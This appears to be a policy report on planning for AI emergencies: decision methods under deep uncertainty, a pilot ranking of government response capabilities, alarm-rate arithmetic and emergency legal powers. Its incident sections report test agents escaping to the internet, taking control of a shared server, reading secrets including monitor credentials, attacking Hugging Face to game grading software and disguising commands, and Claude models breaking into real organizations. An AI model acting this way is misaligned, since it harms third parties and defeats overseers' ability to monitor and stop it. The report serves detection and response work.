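Planners can choose measures that would work in many different futures, watch what happens, and adjust. Researchers have developed methods for this, known as decision making under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when planners cannot agree on how likely the outcomes are, or even on which outcomes are possible. Two of these methods are especially relevant here.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the first, robust decision making, in 2003. They were looking for plans that do tolerably well across many futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. If a government were considering a system for cutting off rented cloud servers, its planners would meet with people who disagree with them and list the options, the criteria for success, and the unknowns, such as how many copies of a rogue AI there might be and how quickly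 it could make more. They would then use a computer model to test the proposal under thousands of combinations of those unknowns, without deciding how likely any of them is.

Next, the planners look for what the cases in which the proposal fails have in common. It might fail, for example, whenever more than a tenth of the copies are running outside the large cloud companies. The planners can change the proposal to fix that weakness and run all the cases again. They consider likelihood only at the end, when they have to judge whether this weakness is likely enough to be worth fixing instead of estimating the probability of every future.

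The computer model is the weak part of this procedure for AI. Flood planners have good equations for how water moves, but nobody has anything comparable for how a rogue AI would spread, so thousands of simulated cases would mostly reflect the modelers' own guesses.

The other method, adaptive pathways, deals with timing. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described it in 2013, and planners have used this kind of approach for flood protection in the Netherlands. Suppose a coastal town's dike will be high enough until the sea has risen by 60 centimeters. The planners list what the town could do next, such as building a storm barrier or moving its lowest streets inland. They work out the conditions in which each measure would stop being enough, and map which measures could follow which. Then they choose a route through the map, carry out the first step, and agree on a signpost, a measurement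 that will trigger the next step.

Suppose a town will need a storm barrier once the sea has risen 60 centimeters, and the barrier takes 20 years to build. If the sea is rising by 1 centimeter a year, the town must start work when the rise reaches 40 centimeters. If it is rising by 2 centimeters a year, the town must start at 20 centimeters. The town must measure the water and begin in time, but it doesn't need to know how high the sea will be in 2080.

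AI planners could draw similar maps. An isolation procedure might be good enough until models can find new flaws in the equipment that isolates them, and tests for that ability would be the signpost. If-then commitments, which tie a stated measure to a stated danger sign, follow the same logic. But planners have decades of warning about rising seas, and may have less about AI. If a cut-off system takes three years to install, and the worrying test result arrives one year before the old procedure fails, the signpost comes too late.

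Planners can rely less on predicting the threat if they do the slow parts of a response early. They might draft the legal powers, sign the contracts and try the equipment at one site, so that the rest takes only months. CEPI's vaccine libraries are based on much the same idea.

### From scenarios to response capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues adapt robust decision making to AI emergencies, using human judgment where flood planners would use a computer model. They first collect scenarios for four types of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks.

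To avoid another list like the American one, they sample each class along three yes-or-no axes. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and they look for a scenario to fill each. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves in a repeating cycle. One combination might describe a widely available agent that has never improved itself and that disrupts the electricity supply. If several scenarios fit the same combination, the team takes the more severe. Four classes would make 32 scenarios, although the pilot had fewer. (The paper gives the number as 28 in one place and 29 in another.)

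The choice of axes determines what planners can find in the exercise. The other three classes each have an axis for whether someone intends the outcome, but loss of control does not, so the sampling may not include both of Gruetzemacher's types of loss-of-control scenario, accidental and adversarial. There is also no axis for speed or the number of copies.

The team then defines each response capability as a function applied to a target. For instance, "contain" applied to "deployment" means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. The team combines the phases of incident response with a list of things governments can act on to get 65 pairs.

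Raters judge each response capability in each scenario. They begin with three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this response capability?
- Deployable (D): could a generally competent government improvise it in the time available, without having prepared it specifically?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could take its place?

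The team then uses two scales from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from negligible to major, where "major" means changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measure the side effects of the government's own action. A score of 1 means the action takes only money and effort, while a 3 means it causes harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the AI system. The team also grades each scenario's severity (S) as 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe, or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

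All of these ratings can change depending on when in the crisis a government acts. The raters therefore divide each scenario into moments and look for the earliest one at which the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know and agree that it should act, and the action would still reach its target. They rate most of the criteria at that moment. They rate the deployable gate at the last moment before delay would make the action less effective or more harmful, because a government with more time can improvise more.

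A decision rule turns the ratings into a ranking. For each response capability, the score is

score = (number of scenarios that meet the rule's condition) ÷ (number of scenarios).

The pilot compares five rules:

| Rule | Condition a scenario must meet | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Helps without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Changes the course of the crisis |
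| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Helps and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, in existential scenarios only |

The paper elsewhere gives a looser version of the worst-case rule that also includes global catastrophes. Suppose raters judged a national internet shutdown necessary and highly effective in some scenario, but with severe side effects (N = 1, E = 3, X = 3). That scenario would count in favor of the shutdown under the load-bearing rule but not under the no-regret rule. Averaging the scores would hide this difference, which is one reason to use conditions instead.

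The deployable gate, which appears in none of the five rules, shows whether a government has to build a response capability in advance or could put it together during the emergency.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves rather than asking a panel of experts. They present the results mainly to show what the method could do, and say that the specific ranking is tentative.

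Under most of the rules, the two highest-ranked capabilities were forms of coordination, namely mobilizing a country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If this held up in a full study, governments could start on coordination without first agreeing how likely an AI emergency is or how much risk they are willing to take. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Mobilizing institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any response capability.

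One of the team's conventions may lead raters to overrate coordination. To make each response capability easier to judge separately, raters assume that whatever it depends on is missing and whatever it hands over to is in place. But a crisis committee mostly hands over to other people, so they rate it as though the agencies it calls on already had the tools they need. In a real emergency, even a well-run committee might find that nobody can isolate the servers.

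Existing institutions could improvise much more of the needed response in the biological and cyber scenarios than in those involving loss of control or concentration of power. The gap between what scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyber. The response capabilities that only existential scenarios called for were all forms of containment, applied to compute, models, deployment and infrastructure.

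In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 response capabilities were necessary at once. This seems to be the pilot's most important result, and it is hard to reconcile with the rankings. Ranking the capabilities implies that each is useful on its own, so a government with a small budget would buy the top few. If a scenario requires 12, the top few might achieve nothing. Even all 12 would not be enough unless they were reliable. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only about 28% of the time (0.9^12).

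By the team's own ratings, 12 is a minimum, because 52 response capabilities were unrated. The true number could still be lower, because raters could mark a measure as necessary if other necessary measures depended on it, and a more imaginative panel might have found substitutes.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Rating the full set with several raters would take thousands of judgments. Ratings for response capabilities that no government has ever used are informed guesses. The scales are too coarse to divide up a budget, and they describe what a generic government would need rather than what any particular one has. The method also has no triggers, so it helps a government decide which capabilities to hold but not when to invest in them. Adaptive pathways could supply the triggers, since its signposts are meant to show when the next investment is due.

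### An invented choice between three investments

An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the decision rule. Suppose a government can afford only one of three investments, all of which cost the same:

- crisis coordination, with duty officers, secure phone lines and regular drills
- a cut-off system for data centers and cloud servers
- a clean-up service that can find and remove copies of a model from household devices

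The planners consider four futures. In three of them, a rogue AI is running in its developer's own data center, on rented cloud servers, or on household devices. The fourth is an ordinary cloud outage with no rogue AI. The table gives the damage each investment would prevent minus any damage it would cause, in billions of dollars.

| Investment | Developer's data center | Rented cloud servers | Household devices | Ordinary outage |
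|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cut-off system | 60 | 40 | 0 | −5 |
| Clean-up service | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The cut-off system does harm in the last column because nervous officials might mistake the outage for an attack and shut down healthy servers.

To compare expected values, the planners need probabilities. Say they settle on 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%, in the order of the table. The cut-off system is then worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × (−5) = 24. The clean-up service is worth 12 and coordination 10, so they should buy the cut-off system.

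Planners can use minimax regret without assigning probabilities. An investment's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best of the three investments in that future. If the rogue AI is on household devices, a government that bought coordination prevents 10 when it could have prevented 100, so its regret is 90. The planners find each investment's largest regret and choose the investment with the smallest one. The largest regrets are 90 for coordination, 100 for the cut-off system and 60 for the clean-up service, so this time they should buy the clean-up service.

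A simple version of the no-regret count is the number of futures in which an investment prevents at least 10. Coordination does this in all four futures and each of the other investments does it in two, so by this count the planners should buy coordination.

| Investment | Expected value | Largest regret | Futures in which it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 10 | 90 | **4** |
| Cut-off system | **24** | 100 | 2 |
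| Clean-up service | 12 | **60** | 2 |

The rules' names are confusing, because the "no-regret" choice has a largest regret of 90. "No-regret" here means that the investment is useful without doing serious harm, even if another choice would have been better.

Expected value is sensitive to the probabilities. If the planners move 7.5 percentage points of probability from the developer's data center to household devices, the cut-off system and the clean-up service have the same expected value, 19.5. Few people would claim to know the odds of an AI emergency that precisely. Minimax regret depends instead on the size of the largest numbers. If the clean-up service would prevent 60 on household devices, rather than 100, coordination would have the smallest maximum regret. If it would prevent only 40, the cut-off system would. The no-regret count barely depends on size, so preventing 10 counts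 the same as preventing 100.

A real government could split its budget. It might set up coordination now, because that helps in every column, and design the clean-up service now but staff it only once tests show that dangerous models can run on household devices. This would be a small adaptive pathway, and it would work only if the government could staff the service before the threat arrived.

### Does a list of scenarios hide a forecast?

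Mengesha and colleagues give their scenarios no weights, because weighting them would require the predictions they want to avoid. They accept that this is not neutral, since the choice of scenarios then determines how much each kind of future counts. In the invented example, if planners count only benefits of 20 or more, much like the decisive-only rule, the cut-off system passes in two of the four futures and the clean-up service in one. If they then split "household devices" into phones, home computers and smart televisions, with the same benefits in each, the clean-up service passes in three of six futures and the cut-off system in two, which reverses the ranking without any new information about AI.

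The American planning scenarios had the same problem. Twelve of the 15 were terrorist attacks, so the list worked like a forecast that gave terrorism a weight of 80%, whether or not anyone believed that number.

Sampling along axes protects against this kind of padding, since each combination gets one scenario and nobody can add three versions of a favorite. But the axes also introduce weights. When every combination has its scenario, half of those for loss of control involve AI systems that improve themselves, so counting across them treats self-improvement as 50% likely. Choosing the more severe of two candidates also tilts the list toward disaster. Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with five possible worlds that the UK government has described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of the worlds, but as a group they fitted one called "Take-off" much better than one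 called "Slow Burn", so planning from them still relies on a forecast of fast progress, though that forecast may be sensible.

Minimax regret avoids the problem with duplicate futures, because copying a column does not change the largest regret in any row. But it is very sensitive to whether the list includes an extreme future. When planners leave out an invasion from space because they think it too unlikely, they have already made a judgment about probability.

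Lord Rees, the astronomer, argued in a Lords debate in January 2023 that planners should make such judgments more openly (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). Resources are limited, he said, so the government needs a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable. He also thought the existing register's two-year period was too short for threats that grow from year to year, and suggested looking perhaps 20 years ahead.

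Rees is right that a government with a limited budget has to do some forecasting, but the forecast can often be much cruder than a risk register requires. If one investment does at least as well as the others in every future, planners can choose it without estimating any probabilities. Where the choice depends on probabilities, they can work out which one matters and roughly the value at which the best choice changes. In the invented example, if the other odds stay the same, a planner comparing the cut-off system with the clean-up service only has to judge whether the chance of a rogue AI on household devices is above or below about 17.5%. If its advisers disagree about that, the government could pay for experiments on how well a dangerous model runs on a home computer before buying either one.

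## How would anyone know that an AI emergency had begun?

Responders can use these capabilities only after somebody has detected the emergency, verified that AI is behind it, and worked out which system is responsible and who runs it. All three steps are harder when the system is new. Security software usually looks for activity that resembles a past attack or departs from a normal pattern, and a new system has no history of either. Investigators who find an intruder may be unable to tell whether it is a person or a machine, since both can use the same tools. The model responsible may also be one its developer has never announced.

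Until July 2026, planners could illustrate these problems only with scenarios. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets that people share.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software. One of them was an unreleased research model that it had trained to be very persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect everything the models could do. But all the agents could fetch software from a shared server. As early as May, agents in training runs were leaving each other notes on that server, and some had found a way through it to the internet. OpenAI's report on the incident describes several times when staff saw part of what was happening.

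| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | No emergency response followed |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to a test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | The shared server had failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw and resumed the tests on July 7 |
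| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged odd use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI staff first saw agents misbehaving nearly eight weeks before anyone stopped the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Escalation was part of the problem. On-call staff identified the message board on June 27, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or see why it mattered.

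On July 8, the day after the tests resumed, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. The evaluation organization METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, later studied the agents' logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one of the company's machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

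Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its security software uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise, and several warnings together revealed the intrusion. The company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing stolen credentials. By July 16, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had established that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model. When staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they contained attack code. The staff switched to a model with published weights on their own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. They advise other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

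OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered almost by accident that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs this from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. A description of the attack had been public for four days before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

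No single decision ended the attack. Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems, and many of the agents' runs ended on July 12 for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI did not act until July 19, eight days after the first breach. In the hours between that day's alert and the order to stop, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything using that family of models by July 23, then found another version still running on July 29. OpenAI thus took ten days to find every running version, even though it had full authority over its own machines.

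### What investigators learned afterward

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's grading software worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. It also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unauthorized means. Someone looking for early signs could have found them in the training records.

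METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the earlier warning signs or the company's response, so the dates in the table above come mostly from OpenAI's own account. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, though it says they are often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised the command it was running, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These two findings are hard to reconcile, which matters because investigators have little other evidence if they cannot trust the logs.

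The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Whoever decides whether to stop a system will therefore usually have to do so before knowing why it is misbehaving.

Anthropic's four incidents took much longer to discover. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. The two victims that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed the break-ins. A wider search in August found a fourth case from January. The models got out through an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake, although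 the instructions stated that there was none. Each agent worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. One model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real.

Verification was slow here too. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real companies because they believed the companies were part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models tended to disregard signs that the targets were real. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

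### Seven warning indicators

Intelligence agencies list the signs they would expect to see before an attack, such as an army moving fuel toward a border, and watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They propose seven indicators, some of which can be seen in a system's behavior, while others require detailed knowledge of the system.

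| Indicator | What it means | Can people observe it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing a goal its operators did not intend while appearing to comply | Hardly; they must infer the goal and judge how well the system could hide it |
| Deception | Causing people to believe something false, by misstatement or omission | Partly; they can check the facts if they have another source |
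| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or operators, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control | Partly; the results may be visible before anyone sees the cause |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing an aim that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation | Usually only once the new situation arises |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually becoming less aligned with its developer's intentions during use | Yes, if they repeat the same measurements |
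| Self-preserving behavior | Acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement | Often, for example when it disables a shutdown script |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what it was allowed | Yes, in access records and bills |

The last two are the most useful for an unfamiliar system because they can reveal a breach even when nobody knows how it happened. They are reliable only if the system cannot alter the records. That may not hold, since in July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

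Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators had already appeared in experiments or real use by February 2026. Spotting one is therefore not enough to declare an emergency. They add a scale of warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator, and at level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers repeated ones. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work.

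The July break-in is hard to place on this scale, because the scale depends on where a system is supposed to be running and works badly once the system is running somewhere else. The agents were in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But they also acquired resources without permission, coordinated against human control and tried to deceive their graders, and a real company suffered harm, which suggests level 4.

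### When should one country alert others?

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, start from incidents rather than from signs inside a system. They want to know when an incident in one country should bring in others, and propose eight criteria:

1. Did an AI system contribute to the incident?
2. Does the incident fall outside the rules, as military uses often do?
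3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights get out, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

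The third criterion leads to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues modeled it on the WHO's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Severe harm that crosses borders also leads to escalation. Less severe cross-border incidents and near misses produce an alert, and everything else is discarded.

The criteria on harm and its spread rest on observed effects, while the third and eighth depend more on what the system can do. Somebody must know whether a model's advice would work to judge whether it really helped with a weapon, and what would have happened next to recognize a near miss. The criteria leave out intent, partly because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. That seems sensible for raising an alarm, but responders will need to establish intent before they choose between a quick automatic reset and a longer isolation.

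Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to neither. In the case they classed as loss of control, a coding agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its work. The framework produced an alert even though nobody had identified the agent's operator or model, so it can work without attribution. It still requires some verification, and it excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A rogue AI that passed for a human criminal would be missed at the first criterion for the same reason.

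The "loss of developer control" criterion might not have helped in July, because it is open to interpretation. Gruetzemacher reserves the term for catastrophic cases, and OpenAI regained control within hours once it tried, but RAND's broader definition would probably cover the break-in. The fourth criterion looks more useful. The events of May 26, June 27 and July 5 all involved agents misusing the same server, and anyone required to assess them together would have had a much stronger case for stopping the tests than each on-call team had alone. But the people applying the criteria would have needed to hear about all three events, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers, who see most early signs, have the least incentive to report them.

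### Why most alarms would be false

The ten incidents say little about false alarms, because Gomez and colleagues mostly chose events that had already attracted attention. A monitor has to find such events among an enormous number of ordinary ones. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions a day, and in one session per million an agent is really trying to break out. The company has a monitor that catches 99% of these attempts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions. (All these numbers are invented.)

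There are 10 real attempts a day, and the monitor catches 9.9 of them on average. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,990 sessions, which is about 10,000. The chance that a given alarm is real is

P(real | alarm) = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of sessions with a real attempt, s the share of real attempts that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless sessions it flags. With p = 0.000001, s = 0.99 and f = 0.001, the answer is about 0.001, so roughly 999 alarms in 1,000 are false. If checking each one took ten minutes, the company would need about 210 people working eight-hour days.

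| Monitor | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Catches every real attempt | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Two independent monitors must agree | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |

Catching more of the real attempts barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Requiring a second monitor to agree raises it a great deal, but only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on records of its own incidents, they missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. A second monitor reading the same text might well make the same mistake. Network records would be a better second source, since they show where the traffic went regardless of what the model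 wrote.

In its last and widest search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first scan was deliberately broad, and most of what it flagged was presumably legitimate, so this ratio is not a false-alarm rate for a finished monitor. Finding four known incidents also doesn't show how many unknown ones a search would miss. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI also cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehavior in open-ended real use. The 99% in the example is probably generous.

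### Early triggers and late ones

A trigger can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm, and H the net harm that responding to a real one would prevent. If p is now the chance that an alarm is real, responding is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, an automatic response is justified when the harm it would prevent is at least about 1,000 times the cost of a false alarm. Ending one agent's session might cost a customer $10 of lost work, so a computer can do it automatically if a real attempt would cause more than about $10,000 of damage. If shutting down a data center costs $10 million, a real event would have to cause about $10 billion of damage to justify doing it automatically on the same evidence. Responding to every alarm this way would also mean up to 10,000 shutdowns a day, and an attacker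 who learned what triggers a shutdown could cause one deliberately.

More disruptive responses should require stronger evidence. Developers have begun to automate the less disruptive ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for its test environments that blocks a suspected escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

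The 30-minute rule changes what happens when people are unsure. On June 27, staff had confirmed that the agents were misusing the server, but the test continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. Under the new rule, they would presumably have paused it, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it tested this with hindsight. Such a rule works only if alarms are rare enough that people take them seriously. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false positives.

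Triggers can also come too late. Gomez and colleagues note that the main reporting laws in Europe and California mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. This keeps false alarms down, but it would be little use against agents that can go from one machine to administrator access in 13 hours. Gomez and colleagues would allow a trigger before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and the damage. Where harm builds up slowly, as with a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users, some harm is always present, so they suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

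Waiting for better evidence is also risky because there may not be another chance to respond. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last.

### Models that recognize a test

The earliest triggers depend on tests before release. A developer might promise, for instance, to add safeguards once a model can break out of a sealed environment. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list evidence that models change their behavior when they detect an evaluation. A dangerous model that behaves well because it has recognized the test would not trigger the safeguards.

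The opposite mistake happened in Anthropic's incidents, where Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic later recreated a similar situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Making tests more realistic could help, but a model that has seen many realistic fake companies may be quicker to assume that a real one is fake.

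Developers can also monitor models in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a new long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, suggests looking for unknown failures in how users respond to a model. A trigger based on users' complaints can catch failures that nobody anticipated, but only if the model does something wrong in front of people who notice and can still report it. That is a reasonable expectation for a faulty assistant, but much less so for a system that acts to avoid detection.

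## Who could order a response, and what plans exist?

OpenAI stopped its tests in July 2026 on its own authority, because the agents were running on its machines. If it had refused, it is unclear which public official could have forced it to stop. Many governments have written plans for AI incidents, but few have given anyone clear power to stop a model.

| Where | Who could order a stop | Status in December 2026 |
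|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, using general emergency powers | Law, but not written for AI |
| United States | The Department of Homeland Security | Bill in Congress |
| California | The state government | Recommendation for a future law |
| European Union | The European Commission, for models on the EU market | Law |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, using temporary emergency regulations | Law, but not written for AI |
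| China | Officials, from county governments up to the State Council | Law, but not written for AI |
| Any country | The developer, on machines it controls | Voluntary, apart from what the laws above require |

### Washington

The main federal plan, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, predates the break-ins. In it, the White House asked NIST to help bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams, and asked CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to add AI to its response playbooks. The plan is policy rather than law. It should help agencies investigate an AI incident, but it gives them no power to order a company to stop.

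In October 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that President Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force could help with escalation, since a worried official now has an obvious person to call. But a president cannot give it powers that Congress has not granted, so it would have to work through existing law.

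The broadest existing law covers national emergencies. Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* cites a count of over 130 statutory powers that become available when the president declares one, including control of domestic transportation and the seizure of private property. Only the president can declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the senator had no power to do so.

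The president can declare an emergency without any particular evidence, because the National Emergencies Act does not define the term. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. It might be harder to find a power that fits an AI emergency. Congress wrote most of the 130 emergency powers for wars, sanctions and disasters, so government lawyers would have to work out which, if any, allowed an official to switch off a privately owned model.

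Several members of Congress want a law that would let the government order an emergency response. A bipartisan bill that Representative Ted Lieu sponsored in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On November 19, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill's emergency authority would cover models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The same week, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act updated their bill, which would create an Office of AI Security and make companies report more kinds of incident.

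None of these is law. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. Gioino expects Sanders to try again in January, this time with a Senate majority behind him. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which goes well beyond an emergency power.

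Bureau of AI objects that "serious and immediate danger" is a matter of judgment rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure what it means. That is a weakness, but a precise trigger could miss dangers its drafters didn't foresee. If Congress had written one in 2025, it might have listed help with biological weapons and attacks on the power grid, and left out 700 agents attacking a software company to learn how a test was graded.

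A law could deal with both problems by setting different requirements for the first order and its renewal. An official might be able to order a three-day stop on fairly weak evidence, such as unexplained activity on servers outside the developer's control, but would have to persuade a judge assisted by technical advisers before extending it. The first order would require less evidence because a false alarm does less harm when the stop is short.

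The bills also assume that a company exists to receive the order. If a thief is running the model, or the developer has published the weights, the developer could obey at once and the model would still run elsewhere.

### California

California has the most developed rules in the United States, though so far they concern information rather than control. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with fires and earthquakes. The public can also report incidents, according to the Governor of California (2025).

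An incident must be reported if, for example, a developer loses control of a model and somebody is injured, or a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the reporting deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it doesn't cover dangerous models trained with less compute, which might include a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one.

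Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Its critics objected, among other things, to a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the narrower law because disclosure and incident reports let lawmakers build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

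The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53, and the state concluded that the attack did not have to be reported. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it fell below the reporting threshold because nobody had been physically hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the original bill, said Newsom should have signed the original. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

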